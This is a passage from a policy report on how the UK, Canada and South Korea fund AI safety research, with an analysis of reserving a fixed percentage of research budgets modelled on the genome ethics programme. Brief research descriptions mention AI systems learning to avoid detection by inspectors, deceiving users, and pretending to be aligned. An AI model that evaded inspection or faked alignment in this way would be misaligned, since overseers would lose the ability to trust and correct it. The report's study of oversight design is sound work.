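Parliament's role was to question the changes afterwards. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said a reorganisation of this kind takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, and asked for an assurance that the institute would keep its momentum. Ruth Anderson, replying for the government, pointed to Narayan's new rank. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that she confirmed the £9.22 billion budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, but reports no similar promise about the institute's £60 million.

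### The Alignment Project

The institute has more than 100 technical staff and does much of its research itself, but it also funds outside researchers. A £5 million fund, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on subjects such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. The Alignment Project is much larger, and it fits a narrow definition of safety better because it funds alignment research.

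The project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, this is about $36 million, compared with $20 million for the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program.

| Type of partner | At the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
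|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | UK institute, UKRI, ARIA, Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Foundations, investors and other organisations | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

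The institute states the amount of only one partner's contribution in its announcement, OpenAI's £5.6 million, so it is unclear how much of the £27 million comes from British taxpayers.

It is also unclear how much of the total is cash. DIGIT reported that the project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at its launch. If the £15 million included these credits, up to a third of it was computing time. A researcher running large experiments may need the credits as much as the money, but cannot pay a doctoral student with them. The credits also probably cost the company less than their listed value, especially if it has spare capacity.

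### Eight hundred applications, sixty grants

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each for relevance, feasibility, originality, the team's ability and whether others could act on the results. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before they submitted full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals in depth.

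Sixty projects in eight countries won grants. They made up about 7.5% of the applications but 59% of the shortlist, so most applicants were rejected at the first and quickest stage. The institute's staff helped with proposals, which probably improved weak plans by good researchers. This help also meant that staff influenced the proposals the reviewers later compared.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the partners' whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000.

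One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers train the checking component to have as little agency as possible. It should not pursue aims of its own, because a system without aims has less reason to deceive anyone. Another component tracks where information from the internet came from and how far to trust it.

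The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to a good outcome. One of their subjects is memory. A developer can erase an AI system's record of an inspection, whereas an employer cannot make an employee forget one. A system that remembered how inspectors caught it breaking a rule might learn to avoid detection, while one without the record would have to behave as if any task could be an inspection. But the system would also lose useful experience, and the project aims to work out such trade-offs.

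Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. An ordinary optimiser works somewhat like a ball rolling with friction through a hilly landscape, where height represents error. The ball settles in a valley that is hard to predict. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, resembles a ball without friction, which keeps moving. The probability distribution for its position is known mathematically, so researchers could in principle predict how likely training is to end in one kind of solution or another. They plan to test the method on larger models and see whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions, though it might prove predictable without giving useful control.

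These projects are less relevant to a company's immediate needs than most product testing, which is a good reason for a public fund to support them. They are also speculative, but a fund with 60 projects can succeed even if many of them fail.

### No second round in 2026

The government expected a second round to open in summer 2026, according to its announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August the institute had closed applications and thought it "unlikely" to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute's website for the programme, states that the first round awarded over £27 million. The 60 projects had apparently used up the money that in February still seemed to be available for two rounds.

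Ministers had not promised Parliament a second round. In a written answer of December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan had described the project only as a consortium distributing up to £15 million. But a researcher who spent the spring preparing an application for the second round had wasted some work. The additional £120 million could pay for another round if ministers and the institute so choose.

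### AI companies on both sides of the table

OpenAI's contribution is 21% of the £27 million and nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch. At the average grant size, it would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, a Particle.news summary, reports that OpenAI said its money would increase the number of grants without influencing which projects are chosen. The UK institute oversees the selection.

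The rules are less clear than those for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, where Open Philanthropy could observe the reviews but not vote. In its announcement, the institute does not explain whether partners can read proposals or who owns the results. Ownership matters because the project also offers researchers venture capital, and investors usually want a company to have rights to the invention it sells.

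The institute also tests models made by companies that contribute to its grants, and these companies give it access voluntarily. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent member of the Commons, complained in the December debate that the institute relies on their goodwill. In May 2026 the Labour member Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, according to Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary debates. She pointed out that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images.

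A company that disliked the institute's findings could therefore withhold both its next model and its next contribution. No company is publicly known to have done so, and £5.6 million is small compared with the institute's own budget. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will depend much more on the companies, because it will receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, alongside £100 million of public money. A law requiring companies to submit their models for testing would reduce the pressure on the institute more effectively than refusing their grant money.

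### Safeguarded AI and a funder with its own statute

ARIA runs a separate £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to give AI systems the kind of numerical safety guarantee that engineers give for bridges and aircraft. Under this approach, people first write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a precise description of which outcomes are acceptable. An AI system then proposes a course of action along with a proof that the risk of an unacceptable outcome is below a set limit. A simpler program checks the proof, and the system may act only if the proof is valid.

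For example, the operator of an electricity grid might require that the chance of the AI system's decisions causing a blackout stay below one in a million per year. Finding a good way to run the grid is hard, but checking a proof that it meets this limit is much easier, so people would not have to trust or even understand the system that wrote the proof. The weak point is the model of the grid's surroundings. If it leaves out a type of storm, there could still be a blackout even if the proof is flawless. Writing a complete model of the world for a general chatbot seems even harder.

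ARIA has a firmer legal basis than the institute. A 2022 act created it, and ministers cannot use their power to dissolve it for its first ten years. It is also largely free to start, redirect or end research programmes without ministers' approval. Its planned budget more than doubles between 2025/26 and 2029/30. Parliament still has to approve the money every year, so that growth may owe more to ministers' enthusiasm for the agency than to the statute.

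Parliament has no more say over ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme than over the institute's grants. DSIT's memorandum lists only ARIA's total, £220 million in 2026/27, so members cannot use it to see the programme's budget or track changes to it.

### Ninety minutes in Westminster Hall

Members who want more AI safety research can ask ministers about it. On 10 December 2025, Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where members of the Commons debate without voting on the subject. The members present agreed to his motion, "That this House has considered AI safety". Unlike the Dutch motion of 2023, it contained no request to the government.

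The debate lasted about 90 minutes, and most backbenchers had three minutes each. Mohamed said that people could lose control of AI and asked for an AI bill and perhaps a dedicated select committee. Ben Lake, from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, wanted a global ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists could make it safe. Adam asked for a stronger statutory remit for the institute. Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, proposed an AI safety agency that could be headquartered in Britain.

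None of the speakers asked for more money for AI safety research or mentioned that the institute had just learned its budget would fall. Chris Evans, who chairs a parliamentary group for writers, made the clearest request for public funding, asking for more support for writing programmes threatened by AI.

Narayan replied that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that companies used its findings to strengthen their safeguards. He would not predict when the government might introduce a bill. When members called for regulation, the government cited the institute as evidence that it was already acting. Ministers did much the same in the House of Lords early in 2026, when peers asked about superintelligence, according to Westminster Brief. One peer proposed that the institute and the Alan Turing Institute jointly convene a commission to investigate rapid progress towards such systems.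 The minister answered by describing the institute's existing tests.

Written questions can be more specific, but they do not always get specific answers. In June 2025 a member asked whether the government would fund research on the reliability and auditability of AI models used in national security. Ten days later the junior minister Feryal Clark replied by citing £2 billion for the government's AI plan, up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £22.6 billion a year for research by 2029/30, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She did not say whether any of this money would fund that research, nor did she mention the £240 million for the institute, announced that same month.

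Members can also sign an early day motion, a statement of opinion that the House rarely debates. The signatures show ministers how many members care about a subject.

Committees have achieved more. They obtained the table that showed the institute's cut and a ministerial letter, published by UK Parliament, that broke down the government's £86 billion research package by purpose. The science and technology committee could also ask how the institute divides its money between testing, its own research and outside grants. The committee's chair, Onwurah, promised in the December debate to keep holding the technology secretary to account. That post and the department no longer exist, so several committees may now have to share the subject.

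### Does it matter that ministers decide?

Britain has funded its government AI safety body more generously and more quickly than the United States has. Sunak's government had a working institute about seven months after announcing £100 million. Healey added £120 million within months of the incidents that worried the government. Funding for the US centre stayed at $10 million a year for three years.

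The institute has also lasted under three prime ministers from two parties, which is fairly strong evidence that it does not need a statute to exist. Each had reasons to keep it, because it gives Britain influence over a technology that American companies dominate, and its testing lets ministers claim to be acting on AI without passing a controversial law.

But those reasons could disappear. A prime minister who wanted better relations with AI companies, or needed savings, could shrink the institute without putting the decision to a vote. The first cut attracted almost no attention, even though it came as models were becoming much more capable. The £120 million could be just as easy to reverse, especially while it has no published timetable.

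A statute would solve part of this. It could require ministers to keep the institute open and publish its findings, and give it a right to test models. It could not guarantee a good budget, since Congress authorized billions for the National Science Foundation that it then did not provide. A smaller reform that would help with funding is to give the institute its own line in the Estimate, with the previous year's figure and an explanation of any change. Members still could not increase the budget, but they would know about a cut before they approved it.

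## Canada and South Korea: a five-year budget and a permanent statute

Canada and South Korea each opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, and each tried to fund it for longer than a single budget year. Canadian ministers promised a sum for five years, so researchers there know roughly how much money to expect until March 2029, but no statute backs the institute. South Korea's National Assembly wrote the country's institute into a law with no expiry date, but there is no known promise of a sum.

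### Fifty million dollars in a package of 2.4 billion

In its April 2024 budget, the Canadian government proposed C$50 million over five years, starting in 2024–25, to create an AI safety institute. Librarianship.ca's *Highlights Budget 2024* quotes the proposal. It was part of a C$2.4 billion package to help researchers and businesses develop and adopt AI responsibly, according to Law360 Canada's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The institute's share was about 2.1%.

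Other items in the package were larger per year. *Federal Budget 2024*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, lists $100 million over five years for the National Research Council, a federal research agency, to help smaller firms build and deploy AI, and $50 million over four years for workers affected by AI. The annual average for the workers' funding is a quarter higher than the institute's.

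The 2.1% also overstates the institute's share of all federal AI money, because the package came on top of the existing $568.8 million Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The Logic described that strategy as mainly a subsidy for universities to recruit and retain leading AI researchers.

Split evenly over five years, the $50 million budget would give the institute $10 million a year. The actual yearly amounts are unclear and probably uneven, since the institute opened more than seven months into the first financial year. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) called the $50 million an "initial" budget, so more funding is possible but not promised.

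Three organisations share the work of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) explains that the federal department for innovation and science leads the institute, and that the National Research Council runs research on government priorities such as cybersecurity and national security. The third organisation, CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), is a Toronto non-profit that funds outside researchers. It gets $27 million, or 54% of the total, which leaves $23 million for the government's own research and all other costs.

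### How binding is a five-year promise?

Parliament passed Bill C-69, which implemented parts of the budget, in June 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Budget approval for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* concludes that this approval "secured" the $50 million, which is probably too strong. Such acts mostly make the changes to law that a budget requires. Departments get most of their money for research programmes from separate appropriation acts, which Parliament passes every year based on the Estimates. The institute needs that approval in each of its five years, and members cannot easily vote on its funding separately because they vote on a department's grants and contributions as one total.

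CIFAR has a funding agreement, which is a firmer commitment than a sentence in a budget. Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists the agreement at $27 million, running from 8 November 2024, four days before the launch, to 31 March 2029. That averages about $6.1 million a year, although the record has no yearly breakdown.

Even this agreement depends on later votes. Under section 40 of the Financial Administration Act, every payment the federal government agrees to make is conditional on an appropriation for the year it is due. If Parliament provided nothing in 2027, CIFAR would have little claim to that year's instalment. But Canadian governments normally treat votes on the Estimates as matters of confidence, so members who refused the money would risk an election. CIFAR therefore has more reason to worry that ministers will ask Parliament for less money.

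Ministers have had reasons to cut the institute's funding. In 2023 the government promised to cut $14.1 billion from its spending over five years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that pays for the institute, puts its group of agencies' savings target at $171 million in 2024–25, rising to $366 million a year from 2026–27. Closing the institute would meet less than 3% of the later target. But ministers created the institute a year after promising these savings, so they were evidently willing to spend on a new priority while cutting elsewhere.

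No later budget is known to have raised, cut or extended the $50 million. The programme continued after Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, but both men are Liberals, and a government of another party would have had less reason to keep Trudeau's promise.

### One-year grants from a five-year budget

CIFAR announced its first ten grants in June 2025. Each project received $100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A project that supported two could spend at most $50,000 on each, and less if it also paid for computing. A team would probably need money from elsewhere, and it would have to start looking for its next grant within months.

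The government promised five years of funding, but researchers received one-year grants. CIFAR had good reason to begin with small, short grants, since it was trying to build a research community and could not yet know which teams would do well. But the usual argument for multi-year funding is that it lets researchers plan, which these grants gave them little chance to do.

The spending also started slowly. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that 12 projects received $2.4 million in 2025. If the ten small grants are among the 12, the other two projects shared $1.4 million. In February 2026 CIFAR committed another $1 million to four Canadian projects in the UK-led Alignment Project, at up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

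By the time 29% of the agreement's term had passed, these awards totalled $3.4 million, or 13% of CIFAR's $27 million. To award the rest by March 2029, CIFAR would have to average about $7.6 million a year, roughly three times the 2025 figure. Money not yet promised to researchers is the easiest to cut, though CIFAR has less left to award than these figures suggest, because it also has to pay staff and run the programme, and it has since announced eight more projects.

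The programme uses a fairly broad definition of safety. In *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), its directors said it would at first focus on current and emerging risks rather than the possibility of a much more intelligent AI threatening humanity's survival. They also wanted safety research to proceed alongside the adoption of AI.

One of the first ten projects fits a narrow definition of safety research well. Yoshua Bengio leads this study of the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, described in CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). Others deal with misinformation. The later group of eight is further from the narrow definition, and CIFAR lists Indigenous data sovereignty and the certification of AI for professional roles among its subjects. Bengio's grant and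 the four alignment projects total $1.1 million, about a third of the $3.4 million. That is a minimum for narrowly defined safety research, because some of the remaining projects probably qualify too.

The short funding horizon will soon become a problem again. A student who began a four-year doctorate in September 2025, when the programme was less than a year old, would finish after CIFAR's agreement had ended. By 2028 CIFAR will be unable to offer even a two-year grant without a renewal. The money will end unless ministers renew it. They may well do so, since an earlier government renewed the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in 2021, four years after its launch. A fixed term also gives them a natural moment to ask whether the research has been any good.

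### A South Korean institute older than its law

The South Korean government began planning its AI safety research institute before a statute was in place. Officials first studied institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. They then decided that the institute would have divisions for safety policy, evaluation and technology, and would sit inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded research organisation.

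ETRI could provide laboratories and administration from the first day, so the institute did not need to build its own. The arrangement may also protect staff, who might be able to move to other ETRI projects if the safety budget fell. But that would not keep the safety research going, and ETRI's managers have many other priorities.

At the launch, the institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, described risks including bias and other technical failures, loss of control over systems that copy themselves, and misuse for hacking or deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Kim said the institute would run deepfake evaluations because the government had already budgeted for countermeasures the following year. The available budget was therefore already influencing what the institute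 researched. The newspaper also reported a staff shortage.

The Korea AI Safety Institute's current structure is similar to the original plan. Its *Organization* lists one section for policy and international work, one for identifying risks and evaluating systems, and one for more fundamental research. The last two are closest to safety research in the narrow sense, but much of the institute's work is policy analysis and cooperation with other countries.

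No separate budget for the institute has been found for 2025 or for the first year the law applied, and there is no reliable public count of its staff, so it is impossible to say whether the law brought it more money. In April 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol announced 9.4 trillion won of investment in AI by 2027. To match the Canadian institute's 2.1% share, the South Korean institute would need about 196 billion won (US$135 million) over that period. It is unlikely to have received close to that much, given that it began short of staff.

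### What the AI Basic Act adds

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened. The law combines 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and took effect on 22 January 2026. When it announced the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed the safety institute and a national AI committee among the bodies that would support AI policy. It also emphasised support for industry, including training data and data centres.

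Article 12 appears to allow, but not require, the minister to operate an institute and the government to contribute to its costs within the limits of the budget. English-language summaries tend to sound firmer. The introduction to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, says that the law "establishes" an AI safety research institute. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the Act called for the minister to establish, designate or operate several bodies, including an institute to research and analyse safety risks.

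Permissive wording would match the law's treatment of data centres. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* notes that under article 25 the government "may" support them financially. Article 37 covers funding in general, but the contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) gives its subject as expanding financial resources to promote the AI industry. That title is a poor basis for demanding money for alignment research, although an official could argue that safety research helps the industry by making its products more trustworthy.

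The Act leaves much of the detail to a presidential decree, which the government can change without a vote in the Assembly. The draft decree that the ministry published in November 2025 covered the institute's designation and operation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*. A future government that wanted to reduce the institute's role could start by amending the decree.

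South Korea's law is permanent but can still be amended. The Korea Legislation Research Institute lists two amending acts, of October 2025 and January 2026, both from before the law took effect. The Assembly passed the second on 30 December 2025, and some of its provisions applied only from 21 July 2026, as the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains. The amended law adds articles on other AI research institutes, including one on bodies meant to secure AI technology. These institutes could compete with the safety institute for the same research budget.

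Some people want to amend article 12 to strengthen the institute. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report from ITIF, an American think tank that often criticises technology regulation, recommends letting the institute evaluate AI systems already in use. This would give it a clearer practical job and probably a better argument for a larger budget.

### The two institutes compared

| | Canadian institute | South Korean institute |
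|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision by ministers | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act |
| Money per year | C$10 million on average | No known figure |
| Share of national AI spending | 2.1% of the 2024 package | No known figure |
| Needs a yearly budget vote | Yes | Yes |
| End date | March 2029 for the promised money | None |
| What a hostile government could do | Close it without a new law | Stop funding it, and repeal article 12 if the Assembly agrees |
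| What happens under an indifferent one | The money runs out in 2029 | The legal basis remains, with whatever budget the institute can get |

Both arrangements are better than the US centre's, which is funded one year at a time and has no statute. But each provides only one of the two protections, multi-year funding or a statute, and a hostile government could seriously damage either institute within a year.

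A Canadian government that wanted to cut the programme would request less money in the next Estimates, and the department would scale back or end it. In South Korea, under a permissive article 12, the minister could probably stop running the institute without repealing anything. Repeal would be more final but would need an Assembly majority, which the president does not always have. However, the Assembly could not restore the institute's budget without the executive's consent.

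The institutes differ more under a government that is indifferent to safety research. Canadian ministers would have to act to continue the programme after March 2029, while South Korea's institute would stay in law unless ministers acted to remove it. Indifferent governments tend to leave things alone, so this is an advantage for South Korea, though its institute might survive for years on a frozen or shrinking budget.

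### Does a statute protect research if the money is optional?

The case for the South Korean approach rests on article 32 as well as the funding clause. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, article 32 requires companies whose AI systems exceed a set amount of training computation to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry. Reading those reports takes technical knowledge, so ministers who closed the safety institute would still need its expertise and might find it cheaper to keep the staff they have.

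That gives the institute some protection, but it favours work the ministry needs immediately, such as checking a company's risk report. The ministry has no comparable legal need for research on why models deceive their users, which may take years and produce nothing a regulator can use. If money became tight, the institute's director would have a good reason to cut that research before the checking.

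A statute can also help when the budget is late. If South Korea's National Assembly has not passed a budget in time, Article 54 of the constitution lets the executive keep spending at the previous year's level for certain purposes, including running agencies and facilities established by law. It is doubtful that this covers an institute that the law only permits a minister to operate. But the article also covers projects approved in an earlier budget, so existing safety research could probably continue either way, while a new project would have to wait for the budget to pass.

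The Assembly would not solve the problem by replacing "may" with "shall". A later minister who disliked the institute could keep a director, two analysts and a website, spend 500 million won a year, and still claim to be operating an AI safety institute. A court could perhaps order a minister to reopen a closed office, but would be much less likely to decide how many researchers it needs.

The South Korean institute has already survived one change of government. Yoon's conservative administration created it, and Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, became president in June 2025. The Act did not take effect until seven months later, so support from both main parties explains the institute's survival at least as well as article 12 does.

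A permissive statute therefore protects an institute's name and legal authority fairly well but hardly protects its research. Canada's promise was probably more useful to a scientist deciding in 2025 whether to start a three-year project, because it specified an amount and an end date. South Korea's law may prove more valuable after 2029 if Canada lets its programme lapse.

South Korea could combine its permanent statute with a multi-year budget, because Article 55 of its constitution lets the National Assembly approve spending for a specified period of more than one year. The executive would have to propose such a budget for the safety institute, and it would give up some of its freedom to cut the institute's funding later. Researchers would then have both a law and a sum they could plan around.

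## Reserving a fixed share of research money for safety

A legislature can reserve a percentage of a research budget instead of a fixed sum. The US Congress did this in 1993, reserving 5% for research on the ethical, legal and social questions raised by human genetics. Some AI researchers have asked for a share of at least a third for AI safety.

### Five percent of the genome budget

James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, announced in October 1988 that part of the Human Genome Project's budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. The project aimed to map and sequence all human DNA, and many people feared what employers and insurers might do with the results. American states had also sterilised people in the name of eugenics within living memory.

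Watson's genome centre at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first gave 3% of its budget to this research and reached 5% in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). Congress wrote this existing practice into law when it passed the NIH Revitalization Act in June 1993. The statute itself, published on the federal document site govinfo, says the director "shall make available not less than 5 percent" of the year's genome research money. This is much firmer than the "up to" that Congress uses for the federal AI centre.

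The 5% rule does not apply in a year when the director certifies to one House and one Senate committee that too few proposals on ethical issues meet the legal requirements for NIH research, which include peer review. A director who wanted to spend the money on sequencing would have to make that claim to the members of Congress who oversee the agency.

The director did not need the clause between 2018 and 2021, when the share stayed slightly above the minimum. The table uses figures from Dolan and colleagues.

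| Fiscal year | Grants budget, $ million | Ethical, legal and social research, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 391 | 21 | 5.4% |
| 2019 | 405 | 21 | 5.2% |
| 2020 | 430 | 22 | 5.1% |
| 2021 | 437 | 23 | 5.3% |

The programme's funding grew fifteenfold, from $1.57 million in its first year, 1990, to $23.5 million in 2023, while prices a little more than doubled. The funding figures come from *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), as Watson's centre is now called.

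NHGRI applies the 5% only to its budget for outside researchers, which leaves out its own laboratories and administration. Figures in NHGRI (2020) imply a total budget of about $604 million for 2020, so the $22 million was 3.6% of the whole. Five percent of the whole would have been $30 million.

### What the money achieved

Before the programme, there was almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology, apart from some narrow technology assessments and sociological studies. The reserved money created a field of research on these effects. *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) notes that the money also made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics research. In 2023, 71% of the money went to research and training grants that investigators had proposed themselves.

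The effects on policy are harder to establish. NHGRI credits the research with informing a 2013 Supreme Court ruling against patents on naturally occurring genes, and with adding "momentum" to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the programme's own staff. Dolan, whose account is also fairly favourable, works at a centre that the programme funds. Congress might have passed the 2008 law anyway.

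Evaluators found the programme better at producing research than at getting it used. In 2005 its advisers said it needed closer ties with genome scientists, a wider range of researchers and better ways of turning findings into policy. An outside panel, in an evaluation published by NHGRI, judged the programme both too broad and too focused, and thought it lacked the leadership to set compelling priorities and act on them.

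Other critics doubted that researchers could be independent of the science that funded them. In 1996 Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, resigned over what she saw as interference by Francis Collins, Watson's successor, who had vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews also reported that Watson had said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Her temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, said it was absurd to spend 95% on sequencing and 5% on its consequences, and suggested an even split.

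The working group had dissolved by 1997, but the research money continued because the statute protected a percentage. It did not protect the group's independence. The Department of Energy, the project's other main US funder, is a rough comparison. It reserved 3% after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989, but the 1993 rule covered only NIH, and the department eventually closed its programme. The department may have lost interest in human genetics for other reasons, so this is only modest evidence that the statute kept the NIH research funded.

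Other governments copied the idea. In 2001 the Dutch government put €189 million into genomics and earmarked 4%, about €7.6 million, for its social, ethical and legal aspects. Two Norwegian programmes, on biotechnology and nanotechnology, set aside 2–5%. *From reading to writing genomes* describes the American programme as a template for funders, despite frequent criticism. A Dutch member of parliament who wanted a fixed share for AI safety research could cite the genomics earmark as a precedent.

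### From 5% to a third

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the best-known proposal for AI in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. They asked large technology firms and public research agencies to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They said this would be comparable to the funders' spending on making AI more capable.

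Their broad definition covers interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities and ways to tell whether a model is only pretending to be aligned. It also covers reducing bias, representing the values of different populations, and defending society against AI-enabled cyberattacks and influence operations. A funder could reach a one-third share much sooner under this definition than under a narrow one.

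Bengio and colleagues argued for the one-third figure by citing the size of the risks and estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, not by calculating it. Those estimates are good evidence of neglect, but they don't show that a third is better than a fifth or a half. Many of the signatories are also AI researchers who could apply for the money.

Later proposals have moved from money to computing power. *How to pace the US frontier*, a tentative set of ideas that the forecasting group AI Futures Project put together in about a week in 2026, would require AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for published safety research. The minimum would start at around 5% and could rise to 25%. Companies would also have to use perhaps 70% to serve customers, which would leave 5% for making models more capable if the safety minimum reached 25%.

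IFP, an American think tank, prefers a trigger to permanently reserving a share of resources for safety. If companies automated AI research to a point that posed severe risks, policymakers would encourage them to move resources into safety research or into spreading the use of existing AI. This avoids diverting resources before there is a clear need. But research takes years, and safety researchers might have little time left once a company had reached that point.

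The 2023 Dutch motion, the yearly US appropriations and Canada's five-year promise do not reserve a fixed percentage of research money for AI safety, though a less prominent bill or motion may.

### Two million dollars or 933 million?

NITRD (2026), a report by the programme that coordinates federal research on computing, gives the latest official count of US federal AI research spending, which is $2.8 billion for fiscal 2026. This is the amount the president requested in 2025, and Congress has since rejected some of his research cuts. About $1 billion of the $2.8 billion is for the AI-related parts of work in other fields, such as cybersecurity, and the remaining $1.8 billion is for "core" AI research.

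| Budget to which the share applies (2026 request) | Total, $ million | 5%, $ million | One third, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research | 2,800 | 140 | 933 |
| Core AI research | 1,834 | 92 | 611 |
| Core AI research, civilian only | 1,170 | 58 | 390 |
| Core AI research at the National Science Foundation (NSF) | 412 | 21 | 137 |
| Core AI research at NIST | 48 | 2.4 | 16 |

The civilian row excludes the defence department, its research agency DARPA and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. A 5% share could mean anything from $2.4 million to $140 million depending on which budget it applies to, so a politician's promise of "5% for safety" means very little until the law specifies the budget.

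Even official counts of the same budget differ. An earlier table from NITRD puts core AI research in fiscal 2024 at $1.79 billion, while the 2026 report puts it at $2.24 billion. The later figure records actual budgets and includes some supplemental money, and the two counts may also treat defence research differently. If 5% were reserved for safety, the choice of count would change the amount by $22 million a year, more than twice the federal AI centre's budget.

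The definition of safety matters just as much. The Federation of American Scientists' sample of grants from the NSF's computing directorate suggested that robustness, safety and interpretability received about 8% of its AI money. If that share still holds across the NSF's $412 million, the agency already spends $33 million on these subjects, and a 5% rule would not redirect any money. A one-third rule would require another $104 million. If only research on alignment and loss of control counted, and it received 2% (an invented figure), the NSF would need another $12 million to reach 5%, or another $129 million to reach a third.

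A 5% rule could even do harm at NIST. The agency has $55 million for AI, so it could meet the rule by spending $2.75 million on safety, little more than a quarter of the federal centre's $10 million. An official who wanted to shrink the centre could cite the rule as proof that the agency was doing enough.

Nobody could check compliance with any of these rules using the figures the government publishes now. NITRD lists interpretability and control within a focus area called "security and resilience of AI systems", but it reports spending by agency and technical field and gives no total for that area. Congress would need to require such a total before it set a percentage.

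### Does a share keep up with AI?

The main advantage of reserving a percentage is that nobody has to renegotiate it as the budget changes. If a research budget grows from $100 million to $200 million, a fixed reserve of $5 million falls from 5% of the total to 2.5%, while a 5% reserve doubles to $10 million. Genome research worked roughly this way, with the grants budget growing by 12% between 2018 and 2021 and the reserved money by about 10%.

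A fixed share also keeps other research from crowding out safety research. In 2000, reviewers found that some genome scientists were still "indifferent or even hostile" to the ethics programme. Their hostility mattered less because the programme's money was reserved, so they could not win it back in yearly budget arguments.

But a fixed share grows only as fast as the public research budget, and AI can advance quickly while that budget does not grow. According to NITRD, funding for all AI research at NIST rose from about $52 million in fiscal 2024 to $55.5 million in 2025. If Congress had given the federal centre a constant share of that funding instead of a flat $10 million, the centre would have received about $10.6 million in the second year, an inadequate increase given how much more capable models had become.

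The amount reserved can also shrink when the research budget does. The president's 2026 request for core AI research was 22% below the 2025 estimate, and a reserve would have shrunk with it. Congress could guard against this by reserving a percentage or a stated sum, whichever was greater, so that safety funding could grow with the budget but not fall below the stated sum.

A minimum share may also become the usual share. NHGRI was still spending 5.3% in 2021, thirty years after it first reached 5%, although genetic testing had spread far beyond the laboratory. This is the best argument for asking for more than 5% at the start. The law could instead require Congress to review the percentage every five years, though a hostile majority could use the review to lower it.

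### Relabelling

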